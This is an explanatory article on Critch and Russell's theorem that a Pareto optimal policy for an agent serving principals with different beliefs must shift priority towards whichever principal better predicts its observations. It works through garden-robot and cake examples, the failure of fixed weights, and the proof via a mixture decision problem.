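# How a policy that serves parties with different beliefs must favour the better predictor

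## What is the problem, and which ideas does it use?

Two parties who jointly obtain an agent must settle how it will act for both of them before it starts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, count anything that follows a policy as an agent, including a robot, a company or a piece of software. Parties with different goals will need a compromise, and if they also hold different beliefs about the world, they will disagree about what any given compromise is likely to bring them. In 2017 Andrew Critch, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved that if no change to the agent's policy would appeal to both such parties, the agent must give more weight over time to the goals of whichever party better predicted what it observed.

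The mathematics is light, as Critch and Russell themselves remark. Most of the care goes into the set-up.

### Principals, policies and agreement

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, mention a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands. Suppose the couple are Alice and Bob, and the robot looks after their garden for a 90-day summer. Alice wants tomatoes and Bob wants beans. Each morning the robot probes the soil, gets a reading of "dry" or "damp", and waters only one of the two beds, because its tank does not hold enough for both.

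Alice and Bob are the *principals*, the parties the agent acts for. Each has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Alice's might give 10 to a full crop of tomatoes, 4 to half a crop and 0 to none, regardless of what happens to the beans. Each also has a *prior*, the probabilities they assign before the agent starts to act. Alice assigns an 80 per cent chance to a dry reading on the first morning, while Bob assigns 40 per cent. Their probabilities differ because they have different *world models*, or views of how the environment behaves and what the agent will observe. Alice thinks the ground drains fast, and Bob thinks a spring keeps it wet.

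An *observation* is whatever reaches the agent through its sensors, here one reading of the probe. A *history* is the record of observations and actions so far, such as "dry, watered the tomatoes, damp" on the second morning. A *policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, that says what the agent does after every possible history. An example is "Water the tomatoes until the third damp reading, and only the beans after that." Even in this small garden, the robot could have any of 32 histories when it acts on the third morning (eight sequences of readings times four sequences of earlier actions), and the policy needs an instruction for each. An instruction may be to choose an action by a weighted coin toss. Critch and Russell also assume that the agent remembers its whole history, so what it saw in June can still affect what it does in August.

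The theorem assumes only that the principals will want a policy that is *ex ante Pareto optimal*, and it does not specify which one they should choose. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if no other policy gives one principal a higher expected utility without giving another a lower one. Each principal calculates expected utility before the policy runs, using their own probabilities, whether or not those are right. If Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 6 under one policy, while under a second Alice expects 7 and Bob still expects 6, then the first is not ex ante Pareto optimal, because switching to the second would raise Alice's expected utility without lowering Bob's.

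Pareto optimality is a weak demand in that even a one-sided policy can meet it. Watering only the tomatoes can be Pareto optimal, since any change that helps Bob hurts Alice. The demand may still be too strong in another respect. In a published review of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* for NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS), an anonymous reviewer doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often prefer a fair arrangement that wastes something to an efficient one that favours the other side. This is a reasonable doubt about what people will agree to, but it doesn't challenge the theorem, which concerns what follows if they do insist on Pareto optimality.

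Critch and Russell also make an assumption they call critical, that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's priors. Alice knows what Bob believes, Bob knows that she knows, and so on, so they have already had the chance to learn from each other. If Bob dug up that corner last autumn and found water, Alice ought to treat his opinion as evidence and move towards it. The theorem applies to whatever disagreement remains after both have adjusted their beliefs as far as they are willing to. The same reviewer thought it impractical to assume that an agent's designer could know the principals' beliefs, since people may be unwilling to reveal them or unable to state them precisely enough.

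### A decision problem with hidden states

Proving anything about policies requires a precise description of the situation in which the agent acts. Critch and his co-authors use a standard one, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step, the world is in a state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation that gives a clue to the state, then takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action (this is what "Markov" means). The cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*.

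Each principal has their own POMDP, which represents what they believe and what they want. Some parts of the two POMDPs must match for both to describe the same robot.

| Part of the POMDP | In the garden | Alice's and Bob's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | How much water lies at root depth, how each bed is doing | May differ |
| Actions | Water the tomatoes or water the beans | The same |
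| Transition probabilities | How soil and plants change by the next morning | May differ |
| Observations | "Dry" or "damp" | The same |
| Observation probabilities | How often the probe reads "dry" when the roots have water | May differ |
| Utility function | The worth of the whole summer, start to finish | May differ |
| Horizon | 90 mornings | The same |

Critch and Russell call two POMDPs compatible when they share a horizon and give the robot the same actions and observations, because any policy for one is then also a policy for the other. The principals need not agree on what kinds of hidden state exist. For example, Bob's model can contain an underground spring that Alice's cannot represent.

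The utility function in this version scores the entire sequence of states and need not split into daily rewards. For example, Alice may care only about the crop in September. This generality doesn't complicate the proof, and it lets the theorem cover goals that daily rewards can't express.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Since the principals' models give different probabilities to the same readings, the readings bear on which model is the better one. Bayes' rule says by how much. Its handiest form uses odds:

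new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that one model gave to what the robot observed, divided by the probability that the other model gave to it. Suppose a neighbour with no opinion about the garden starts at even odds, 1 to 1, between Alice's model and Bob's. The first reading is dry. Alice's model gave that a probability of 80 per cent and Bob's gave it 40, so the likelihood ratio is 2, and the neighbour's odds move to 2 to 1 in favour of Alice's model, a probability of two thirds. If both models give the same probabilities every morning, whatever the earlier readings were, a second dry reading doubles the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The third reading is damp. Alice's model gave that 20 per cent and Bob's gave it 60, so the likelihood ratio is one third, and the odds fall to 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent.

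Even a poor model gains from this if it gave the readings a higher probability than its rival did. So far, the neighbour's calculation covers only beliefs, not who gets the water. Surprisingly, Critch's theorem shows that the same multiplication also governs the priority the agent gives to each principal's goals.

### Harsanyi's theorem, for parties who share their beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi gave the older answer to the question of shared control in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His answer uses *expected utility*, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold: every member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the group does too, and the group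 follows its members wherever they are unanimous.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with fruit to show why the value to a group is a weighted sum of the values to its members. Ann and a companion both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.5 to her companion. Compare two prospects that depend on a fair coin toss. In the first, Ann gets an apple and her companion a strawberry if the coin lands heads, and both get coconuts if it lands tails. In the second, Ann gets an apple and her companion a coconut on heads, and Ann gets a coconut and her companion a strawberry on tails. Both prospects give each person an even chance of the fruit they prefer to a coconut, so neither person minds which prospect they face, and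 the group must rank the two as equal. It follows that the value of the apple and strawberry together is the value of the apple alone plus the value of the strawberry alone. If the group gives each person a weight of one half, the pair of fruits is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The argument requires everyone to believe that the coin is fair. Suppose the companion thinks that heads has a 70 per cent chance. He then prefers the first prospect, where heads brings him the strawberry, so the two prospects are no longer equal for everyone. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) note that Harsanyi's framework assumes that all individuals agree on the probabilities and differ only in what they want. They find this restrictive because much real disagreement is about how to reach goals that everybody shares, such as peace and prosperity. *Consistent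 Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine learning paper, attaches the same caveat to the theorem.

For a jointly owned agent, Critch and Russell put Harsanyi's result in terms of policies. When the principals share their beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to one. (If one weight is zero, the sum ignores that principal, and ties need some care.) Imagine for a moment that Alice and Bob agree about the soil and have four policies to choose from. The first gives them expected utilities of 10 and 0, the second 7 and 6, the third 0 and 10, and the fourth 4 and 5. With equal weights the sums are 5, 6.5, 5 and 4.5, so the robot follows the second policy. If Alice has a weight of 0.8, perhaps because she paid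 for most of the robot, the sums are 8, 6.8, 2 and 4.2, and it follows the first. No weights make the fourth policy win, since the second is better for both of them.

So Alice and Bob have only one number to bargain over. Once they fix it, it stays the same for all 90 mornings, whatever the probe reads. The robot uses the readings to work out which bed needs water, but they don't affect whose crop counts for more.

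### The three papers and their motive

Critch published his theorem alone in January 2017. He and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, restated it that October in *Servant of Many Masters*. In December 2018 they and Nishant Desai presented a third version at NeurIPS in Montréal, with a small simulated agent that followed the rule. The third paper's title refers to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Another of the NIPS reviewers objected to the name, with some justification, since the models are known from the start and the agent calculates its actions from them, which is planning under uncertainty. The motive throughout was to make shared control of AI more attractive than a race. Critch and Russell picture two nations that cannot agree on a policy for a jointly owned system, so each builds its own under time pressure, with less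 time to make it safe. They report that averting such a race was Critch's main reason for starting the work, though they also have milder cases in mind, such as office software that a whole team controls. In *New paper*, its announcement of the 2017 result, MIRI describes the practical hope as a method for finding policies that every party prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing.

Under these definitions, the principals need not be separate people or states. They can also be the internal values of a single *composite agent*, whose behaviour results from several values, each with its own goal and possibly its own world model. Such an agent also has to act on one policy, so we can ask whether the values whose world models predict better must gain weight at the expense of the rest.

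## Why does a fixed weighting of the parties fail when their beliefs differ?

The obvious way to run an agent for several principals is to fix a weight for each of them once and, after each observation, have the agent take the action with the highest weighted sum of the utilities they can now expect. Harsanyi's theorem, which seems to justify this method, covers only parties who share their beliefs, a condition that Critch described in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) as an unstated background assumption. Alignment researchers usually cite the theorem to justify adding up people's preferences to decide what an AI system should do, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the practice.

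### A cake of unknown colour

Critch gives a simple example of what goes wrong when the parties don't share beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or split it equally between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares what the other gets. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but they disagree about what it will be. Alice believes there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be red and a 10 per cent chance that it will be green, and Bob believes the reverse.

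In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the parties disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, whereas in Critch and Russell they disagree about the cake itself. Both versions use the same numbers.

With three options for each colour, the robot has nine policies that don't involve tossing a coin. Each principal values each policy according to their own beliefs.

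| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| **All to Alice** | **All to Bob** | **27** | **27** |
| Split | All to Alice | 21 | 2 |
| Split | Split | 20 | 20 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Alice | 3 | 3 |
| All to Bob | Split | 2 | 21 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

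Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from the policy in bold (the colour policy), because she is 90% sure that the cake will be red and go to her. Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, because he is 90% sure that it will be the other colour and go to him. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20 for certain. Both therefore prefer the colour policy, so splitting is not ex ante Pareto optimal.

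Whether the parties reach an agreement can depend on the difference between 20 and 27. Critch explained to Filan that each party to a negotiation has a fallback, the best they can do without a deal. A plan that misses a mutual gain may needlessly leave someone worse off than their fallback. Suppose Alice could buy herself something worth 23 without a deal. She would reject an agreement to split the cake but accept the colour policy.

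### Why no fixed weight produces the colour policy

Let *r* be a fixed weight on Alice's utility, somewhere from 0 to 1, with 1 − *r* on Bob's. The robot looks at the cake and then picks the action with the highest weighted sum. By then nobody is uncertain about anything that matters, since Alice and Bob agree on who gets how much cake under each action. The scores are:

- all to Alice: 30*r*
- split: 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*) = 20
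- all to Bob: 30(1 − *r*)

The colour does not appear in any of these. To give Alice the whole cake when it is red, the robot needs 30*r* to be at least 20, so *r* must be at least 2/3. To give Bob the whole cake when it is green, the robot needs *r* to be at most 1/3. No value of *r* meets both conditions, so no fixed weight can produce the colour policy.

Critch and Russell prove the stronger claim that every policy the fixed-weight rule can produce is worse than the colour policy for at least one of the two principals. They do this by going through the possible values of *r*.

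If *r* is below 1/3, giving Bob the whole cake scores more than 20 and beats the other options. Bob then gets the cake whatever its colour, and Alice expects 0 instead of the 27 she would expect under the colour policy. If *r* is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, giving the whole cake to either principal scores less than 20, so the robot always splits it and each principal expects 20 instead of 27.

When *r* = 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob tie at 20. The rule allows either, so the robot could let the colour decide. Critch points out that a proof has to rule out this loophole. Suppose the robot gives Bob everything with probability *q*(red) if the cake is red and *q*(green) if it is green, and otherwise splits it. Alice never gets more than half the cake, so she can't expect more than 20, which is again less than 27. She reaches 20 only if both probabilities are 0, that is,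 if the robot always splits. The printed proofs in both papers mistakenly give the condition as both probabilities being 1, but then Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0. This slip doesn't affect the result, because the proof uses only the upper limit of 20.

The remaining cases are the same with Alice and Bob swapped. At *r* = 2/3, splitting ties with giving everything to Alice, so Bob can't expect more than 20. Above 2/3, Alice always gets everything and Bob expects 0.

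Measuring Alice's utility on a different scale would not help either. Doubling all her utilities has the same effect on the robot's choices as raising *r*, and the proof already covers every value of *r*.

Some fixed weights still allow a Pareto optimal policy, though. Always giving Bob the cake is one such policy, although it is one-sided. Another is possible when *r* is exactly 1/3, because the robot can then break ties by splitting a red cake and giving Bob a green one. The table gives this policy a value of 18 for Alice and 29 for Bob, and no other policy improves on that for both. But the designer would have to set *r* to exactly 1/3 and add a rule for breaking ties by colour, which the weights don't supply. For all the weights in the middle, which two roughly equal partners would presumably want, the fixed weighting gives 20 each.

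### Weights that follow the observation

What does work is to multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that they gave to what the robot saw. Let Alice and Bob start with a weight of one half each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, their current weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are now:

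- all to Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27
- split: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20
- all to Bob: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3

So the robot gives Alice the cake. If the cake is green the current weights are reversed, and Bob gets it. This is the colour policy. (The 27 in this list is the score of one action after a red cake. It matches the 27 that Alice expected beforehand only because the starting weights are equal and the two sets of beliefs mirror each other.)

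If Alice's current weight is *c*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*c* and splitting it scores 20. She therefore gets the whole cake only if *c* is above 2/3, which means her weight must be more than twice Bob's. When the starting weights are equal, the likelihood ratio must be above 2, and with 90/10 beliefs it is 9.

Now suppose Alice gives red a probability of 60 per cent and Bob gives it 40 per cent. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as the theorem requires. Giving her the whole cake then scores 18, less than the 20 from splitting it, so the robot splits it. It also splits a green cake, so the change in weights doesn't affect who gets cake. Alice and Bob still disagree about the colour, but neither would gain by betting on it. By their own beliefs, the colour policy would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than the 20 they get from splitting.

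The threshold is 2/3 because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth 15, half the value of a whole one, the threshold would be 1/2, and with equal starting weights the slightest disagreement about the colour would lead to a bet. If half a cake were worth 27, even 90/10 beliefs would only make Alice and Bob indifferent between betting and splitting the cake. The effect of a disagreement on the agent's behaviour therefore depends on both how far apart the principals' beliefs are and what they give up by not compromising.

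Small disagreements can still add up. Suppose there are two cakes, one after the other, both principals regard the cakes' colours as independent, and each principal adds up the value of what they get from each cake. With 60/40 beliefs, a red first cake makes the odds 1.5 to 1 in Alice's favour, and the robot splits it. If the second cake is also red, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, and Alice gets all of the second cake.

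The starting weights also affect the policy, but with 90/10 beliefs, any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 18 to 82 per cent) leads to the colour policy. If she starts at 0.9, a red cake raises her weight almost to 1, and she gets the whole cake. A green cake lowers her weight to exactly one half, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and the robot splits the cake. Alice then expects 29 from the policy and Bob expects 18. If the robot had kept her weight at 0.9 after seeing the cake, she would have got the whole cake whatever its colour.

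### Averaging the beliefs first

A designer might try to remove the disagreement before the robot acts. The robot could average Alice's and Bob's beliefs, add their utilities with fixed weights, and then plan like any agent with a single set of beliefs and a single goal.

With equal weights, the averaged belief gives red a probability of 50 per cent. Under that belief, the colour policy is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to Alice and 15 to Bob, so its weighted sum is 15. Splitting has a weighted sum of 20, so the robot splits the cake, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the colour policy.

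A different blend of the beliefs would not fix the plan. If the designer trusts Alice more and settles on 70 per cent for red, the colour policy is worth 21 to Alice and 9 to Bob, which still averages 15. Unequal weights on the utilities don't help either, because once the robot has seen the cake, its scores are the ones in the proof above, which don't depend on colour. A blended belief would be useful if the robot could learn something from the colour about what its actions would do, but here it can't. The colour was relevant only because Alice and Bob expected different ones, and blending their beliefs removes that difference.

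Economists have proved general impossibility theorems about averaging beliefs and values separately, so the problem is not limited to the cake example. Someone who holds the averaged belief may reply that the colour policy is the wasteful one, since it yields 15 rather than 20. Whether such bets should be respected is a separate dispute, and Critch told Filan that he doesn't put forward his result as a norm. The cake example shows only what Alice and Bob would both choose in advance, each going by their own beliefs.

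### Where the fixed weights belong

Desai and colleagues write that an agent which optimises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities is not, in general, ex ante Pareto optimal. They also prove that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. These statements can seem contradictory, but they are consistent because they concern expectations formed at different times.

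Fixed weights are correct when the agent uses them to choose a whole policy and applies them to the expectations each principal forms in advance from their own prior. With both weights fixed at one half, the colour policy scores ½ × 27 + ½ × 27 = 27, the highest score in the table. Always splitting the cake scores 20, and the two policies that split it in one case and give it all to the likelier winner in the other each score 23.5.

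To see where the shifting comes from, write out the same sum for any policy and collect the terms by colour:

- red: ½ × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + ½ × 0.1 × (Bob's utility)
- green: ½ × 0.1 × (Alice's utility) + ½ × 0.9 × (Bob's utility)

The robot's choice of what to do with a red cake affects only the first line, so it can make that choice using the first line alone. Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's there, because the equal weights of one half are multiplied by the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to a red cake at the start, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that maximises the fixed sum over whole policies therefore behaves, after each observation, as if its weights had shifted.

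Fixed weights fail when the agent reapplies them to expectations formed after the observation. Once the robot has seen a red cake, everyone is certain that it is red, and each principal's expected utility no longer depends on how likely they thought red was. The first line becomes ½ × (Alice's utility) + ½ × (Bob's utility). This drops a factor of 0.9 from Alice's side and 0.1 from Bob's, which changes the balance between them. In the opening pages of Critch and Russell, only the phrase "given its observations" shows that this is the rule being criticized, and it is easy to miss.

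The same step is harmless when Alice and Bob share beliefs. If both gave red a 90 per cent chance, the first line would be 0.9 × (½ × Alice's utility + ½ × Bob's utility). Dropping the 0.9 would scale every action's score by the same factor and leave their order unchanged, so the agent would act the same whether it applied the fixed weights before or after looking. Mongin and Pivato (2018) draw a related distinction in welfare economics, between a criterion that respects people's unanimous preferences before an uncertainty is resolved and one that respects them afterwards. A society can endorse both criteria under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people have to form their own.

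## What does the theorem say, and how is it proved?

The cake example has one observation and one decision. Critch's theorem covers policies with any finite number of both, and it turns Pareto optimality, a property of a whole policy, into a condition on each decision. A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and together equal to one, such that after every history the agent takes an action with the highest score on this formula:

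w₁ × P₁(o | do a) × E₁(x) + w₂ × P₂(o | do a) × E₂(x)

The letter o stands for the observations so far, a for the actions so far, and x for the action under consideration. If principal 1 is Alice, her half of the formula reads as follows:

- w₁ is Alice's starting weight, which never changes.
- P₁(o | do a) is the probability that Alice's prior gave to these observations, supposing that the agent took these actions.
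- E₁(x) is the utility Alice would expect if the agent did x now and kept to the policy afterwards. The agent works this out from Alice's own world model, updated on everything it has seen.

Alice's current weight is w₁ multiplied by P₁, rescaled so that the two principals' weights sum to one. Each additional principal adds a term of the same kind, and Critch and Russell note that essentially the same proof still works.

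Under the formula, the agent must shift priority towards the better predictor and judge what is good for each principal by that principal's own model. The garden robot therefore never settles on a single view of the soil. If Alice's model predicts the readings badly, she loses priority, but the robot still uses her model, not Bob's, to estimate what watering the tomatoes would do for her.

E₁ and E₂ depend on what the agent will do later, so a designer has to compute the policy backwards. The agent does nothing after the last morning, so the formula determines that morning's action for every possible history. The designer can then work out the actions for the second-to-last morning, and so on back to the first.

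### A run of four cakes

Suppose the robot sees four cakes in turn. Alice gives each a 70 per cent chance of being red and Bob gives it 50 per cent, and both regard the colours as independent. Their starting weights are equal. The cakes turn out to be red, red, green and red.

| Cakes so far | Alice's probability for this run | Bob's probability for this run | Odds, Alice to Bob | Alice's current weight |
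|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Red | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.58 |
| Red, red | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.96 to 1 | 0.66 |
| Red, red, green | 0.147 | 0.125 | 1.18 to 1 | 0.54 |
| Red, red, green, red | 0.1029 | 0.0625 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.62 |

Both probabilities shrink with every cake, because any particular run of colours is unlikely, but only their ratio matters. A red cake multiplies Alice's odds by 1.4 and a green one by 0.6, so one green cake undoes about one and a half red ones.

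If Alice and Bob value each cake as before and add up the values, Alice gets a whole cake only when her current weight is above 2/3. After the second cake her weight is 0.662, just below 2/3, so the robot splits all four cakes. If the third cake had also been red, her weight would have risen to 0.73 and the robot would have given her that whole cake.

### From Pareto optimality to a weighted sum

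The proof starts from the fact that the robot can toss a weighted coin before its first action to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one to the end. Suppose there is a single cake, beliefs are 90/10, and the coin is fair. One option is the colour policy, which is worth 27 to each principal. The other gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and splits it if it is green, which is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. Before the toss, Alice expects 28 and Bob expects 22.5.

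Each policy can be drawn as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Tossing a coin, biased as needed, to choose between two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex shape. Since there are finitely many observations, actions and steps, there are finitely many policies without coin tosses, and the shape is a polygon. The nine policies for the cake give a hexagon with corners at (3, 3), (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30). Always splitting the cake, at (20, 20), lies inside it.

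A Pareto optimal policy must lie on the upper right boundary, since from anywhere else in the polygon it is possible to move right without moving down, or up without moving left. At any point on that boundary, we can lay a ruler against the polygon so that all of it falls on one side and the ruler never slopes upwards. The slope of the ruler gives the weights. Every point along its edge has the same value of

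w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility)

and only points on the far side have a higher one. As the polygon has no points there, the policy maximises the sum. The converse is simpler when both weights are positive. If a policy maximises the sum, no other policy can raise one principal's expectation without lowering the other's, because that would raise the sum.

This argument is much older than its use here. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Stuart Armstrong with a version of it and calls the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics virtually the same theorem. The post applies the argument to one person with several competing values, such as their own welfare, their family's and the survival of civilisation.

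The theorem needs the robot to be able to toss a coin at the start. Suppose a robot that cannot randomise has just three policies, worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to its two principals. The middle policy is Pareto optimal, since either alternative would leave one principal worse off, but no weights select it. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted sum is 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. If the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two, each principal can expect 5, so the middle policy is no longer Pareto optimal.

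### The mixture problem

The weights can also serve as the probabilities of a coin toss that happens before the robot starts, with w₁ for heads and w₂ for tails. On heads, the world behaves as Alice's model describes and the robot must maximise Alice's utility. On tails, Bob's model and utility apply instead. The robot never sees the coin, so it has to act on whatever its observations reveal about the result. This is the *mixture problem*, a single POMDP with one set of probabilities and one utility function.

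The robot's expected payoff in this problem is w₁ times what Alice expects from the policy plus w₂ times what Bob expects from it, which is the sum from the previous step. So a policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is the best policy for the mixture problem under some weighting of the coin (subject to a detail about zero weights, explained below). Desai and colleagues describe the construction as a generalisation of a familiar one in Bayesian reinforcement learning, where an agent is unsure which of several models is true.

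Critch calls the coin a fiction, and nobody has to believe in it. It is an odd fiction because it links the facts about the soil to whose crop matters. Critch uses it to turn a problem about two people into one about a single agent, for which the mathematics already exists.

It also explains why the colour of the cake is worth looking at. In the mixture problem, a red cake is evidence that the coin landed heads. With equal weights, Alice and Bob can expect at most 20 each if the robot decides without looking, but they can expect 27 each if it looks. Each would therefore give up as much as 7 to have the robot look.

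### Where the changing weights come from

Under Richard Bellman's principle of optimality (1957), the best policy for a single decision problem is to take, after each history, the action with the highest expected utility given that history, assuming that the agent will also act optimally from then on. This choice doesn't depend on the policy's earlier instructions or on what the agent would have done after different observations. Critch remarks that this fact can help explain why the sunk-cost fallacy is a fallacy. Bellman's principle is often stated for rewards that add up over time, but this version also covers a utility function that assigns a single value to the whole summer.

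In the mixture problem, the expected utility of an action x has two parts:

(probability of heads given the history) × E₁(x) + (probability of tails given the history) × E₂(x)

Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities. The chance of heads started at w₁, and Alice's model gave the observations a probability of P₁, so the chance of heads is now

w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂)

This is Alice's current weight. The chance of tails has the same denominator and the numerator w₂P₂. Since the denominator is the same for every action, multiplying the scores by it doesn't change which action scores highest. This gives w₁P₁E₁(x) + w₂P₂E₂(x), the formula in the theorem.

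The "only if" part of the theorem strictly holds only for histories that the policy can lead to. If a Pareto optimal policy always waters the tomatoes on the first morning, its instructions for what to do after watering the beans that morning are never used. The policy would remain Pareto optimal even if those instructions were absurd.

### When the principals agree

Harsanyi's result follows if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, because P₁ then equals P₂ after every history. As with the cake, we can drop this common factor, which leaves w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x). Both expectations use the same probabilities, so this sum is the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with constant weights.

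The weights also stay fixed under a weaker condition. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the chance of every reading the probe could give, but Alice thinks the soil lacks a nutrient that the probe can't detect. No observation favours either model, so both principals keep their starting weights all summer. The robot still has to use Alice's model to estimate the tomatoes' value to her and Bob's model to estimate the beans' value to him. For the weights to move, the principals must disagree about something that the agent will observe.

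### What moves a weight

A principal gains no weight by predicting the agent's own actions. The "do" in the formula, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the calculation takes the actions as given and includes only how likely the observations were as a result. Suppose the policy tells the robot to toss a fair coin each morning to decide which bed to water, and Alice correctly guesses that it will water the tomatoes. She gains no weight, because both principals know the policy and must give that action a probability of one half, so this factor would cancel in the likelihood ratio.

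Actions still matter indirectly, because they determine which predictions are tested. If the robot waters the beans, the next reading tests each model's prediction for the soil after the beans are watered. Their predictions for watering the tomatoes instead remain untested.

If a principal gave zero probability to an observation that then occurs, that principal's weight becomes zero, and no later multiplication can raise it. Suppose Alice is certain that every cake will be red, Bob thinks each is equally likely to be red or green, and a green one appears. The robot will ignore Alice from then on, even if the next hundred cakes are red. If she had allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of green, and her weight had started equal to Bob's, the green cake would have cut it to 1/500 of his. Each red cake after that would have almost doubled her weight relative to his, and nine in a row would have brought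 it slightly above his.

This harsh rule follows from what Alice wanted at the start. She believed that a green cake was impossible, so she expected to lose nothing by conceding everything in that event, and to gain from any concession Bob made in return in other cases. If both principals gave an observation zero probability, every action scores zero, so the policy may choose any action.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the utility function it multiplies. Suppose Alice reports her values for no cake, half a cake and a whole cake as 0, 200 and 300 instead of 0, 20 and 30. Her preferences are the same, since both scales give the same ranking of gambles. But with equal starting weights and 90/10 beliefs, the robot now gives her a red cake and splits a green one, whereas before it would have given the green one to Bob. To restore the original policy, the principals would have to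 cut her starting odds to 1 to 10. Equal weights therefore don't mean equal treatment until the parties have agreed on a common scale. The proportional change in a weight doesn't depend on the scale, so a red cake still multiplies Alice's odds by nine.

### What the assumptions do

The principals must know the policy, because otherwise they couldn't say what they expect from it. Assuming that they also have common knowledge of their differing priors is more demanding. By Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, two people who start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's current opinions cannot disagree. Critch told Filan that a common prior is unrealistic, since people differ in genes, culture and education. He was just as doubtful that people who disagree have common knowledge of their disagreement. Two people may argue over whether a loss of privacy would distress anyone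 without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". That is a fair point, but it also counts against his own theorem, which assumes common knowledge of the priors.

Critch suggests that if Bob has seen more than Alice, she might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for his information, but the theorem doesn't cover that trade.

A party can sometimes gain by misreporting its beliefs. Critch listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems, although a reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought the rule removed the problem of cheating, since each party gains by supplying a model that explains the observations well. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is 90 per cent sure of red, claims to be only 50 per cent sure. If the cake is red, she still has enough weight to get all of it. If it is green, overstating the chance of green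 leaves her with a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.1, which is enough to make the robot split the cake. Her expected utility by her real beliefs rises from 27 to 29, while Bob's by his own beliefs falls from 27 to 18.

The agent needs its full memory to keep track of the weights. If it remembered only the latest cake, it could not tell whether Alice had predicted the earlier ones. It must also remember the result of any coin toss at the start to stick to the policy it chose. Critch told Filan he let the agent remember everything it had done, including that toss, because this makes the theorem stronger.

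The finite horizon gives the backward calculation a last step to start from and helps make the set of achievable points a polygon. Without such a limit, there may be no best policy, for instance if every policy has another that is slightly better for both principals. *proof of fungibility theorem*, the appendix to the LessWrong post, states that a Pareto optimum exists if the set of achievable points is bounded and includes its own boundary.

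Commitment is probably the hardest assumption to meet in practice. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob expects nothing from the colour policy and would rather back out. If he can withdraw the robot then, and Alice knows this, the policy worth 27 to each was never really available. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell hope that such agreements will make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to honour them after the observations come in.

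The set-up also treats the principals as ideal Bayesians, whose beliefs change only when they observe something. People and computers can also reach new conclusions by reasoning longer about what they already know. Critch told Filan that ignoring this is a major shortcoming of the framework. For example, if a principal spots an error in their own model in July, the theorem gives them no way to correct the prior that the robot has been using since June.

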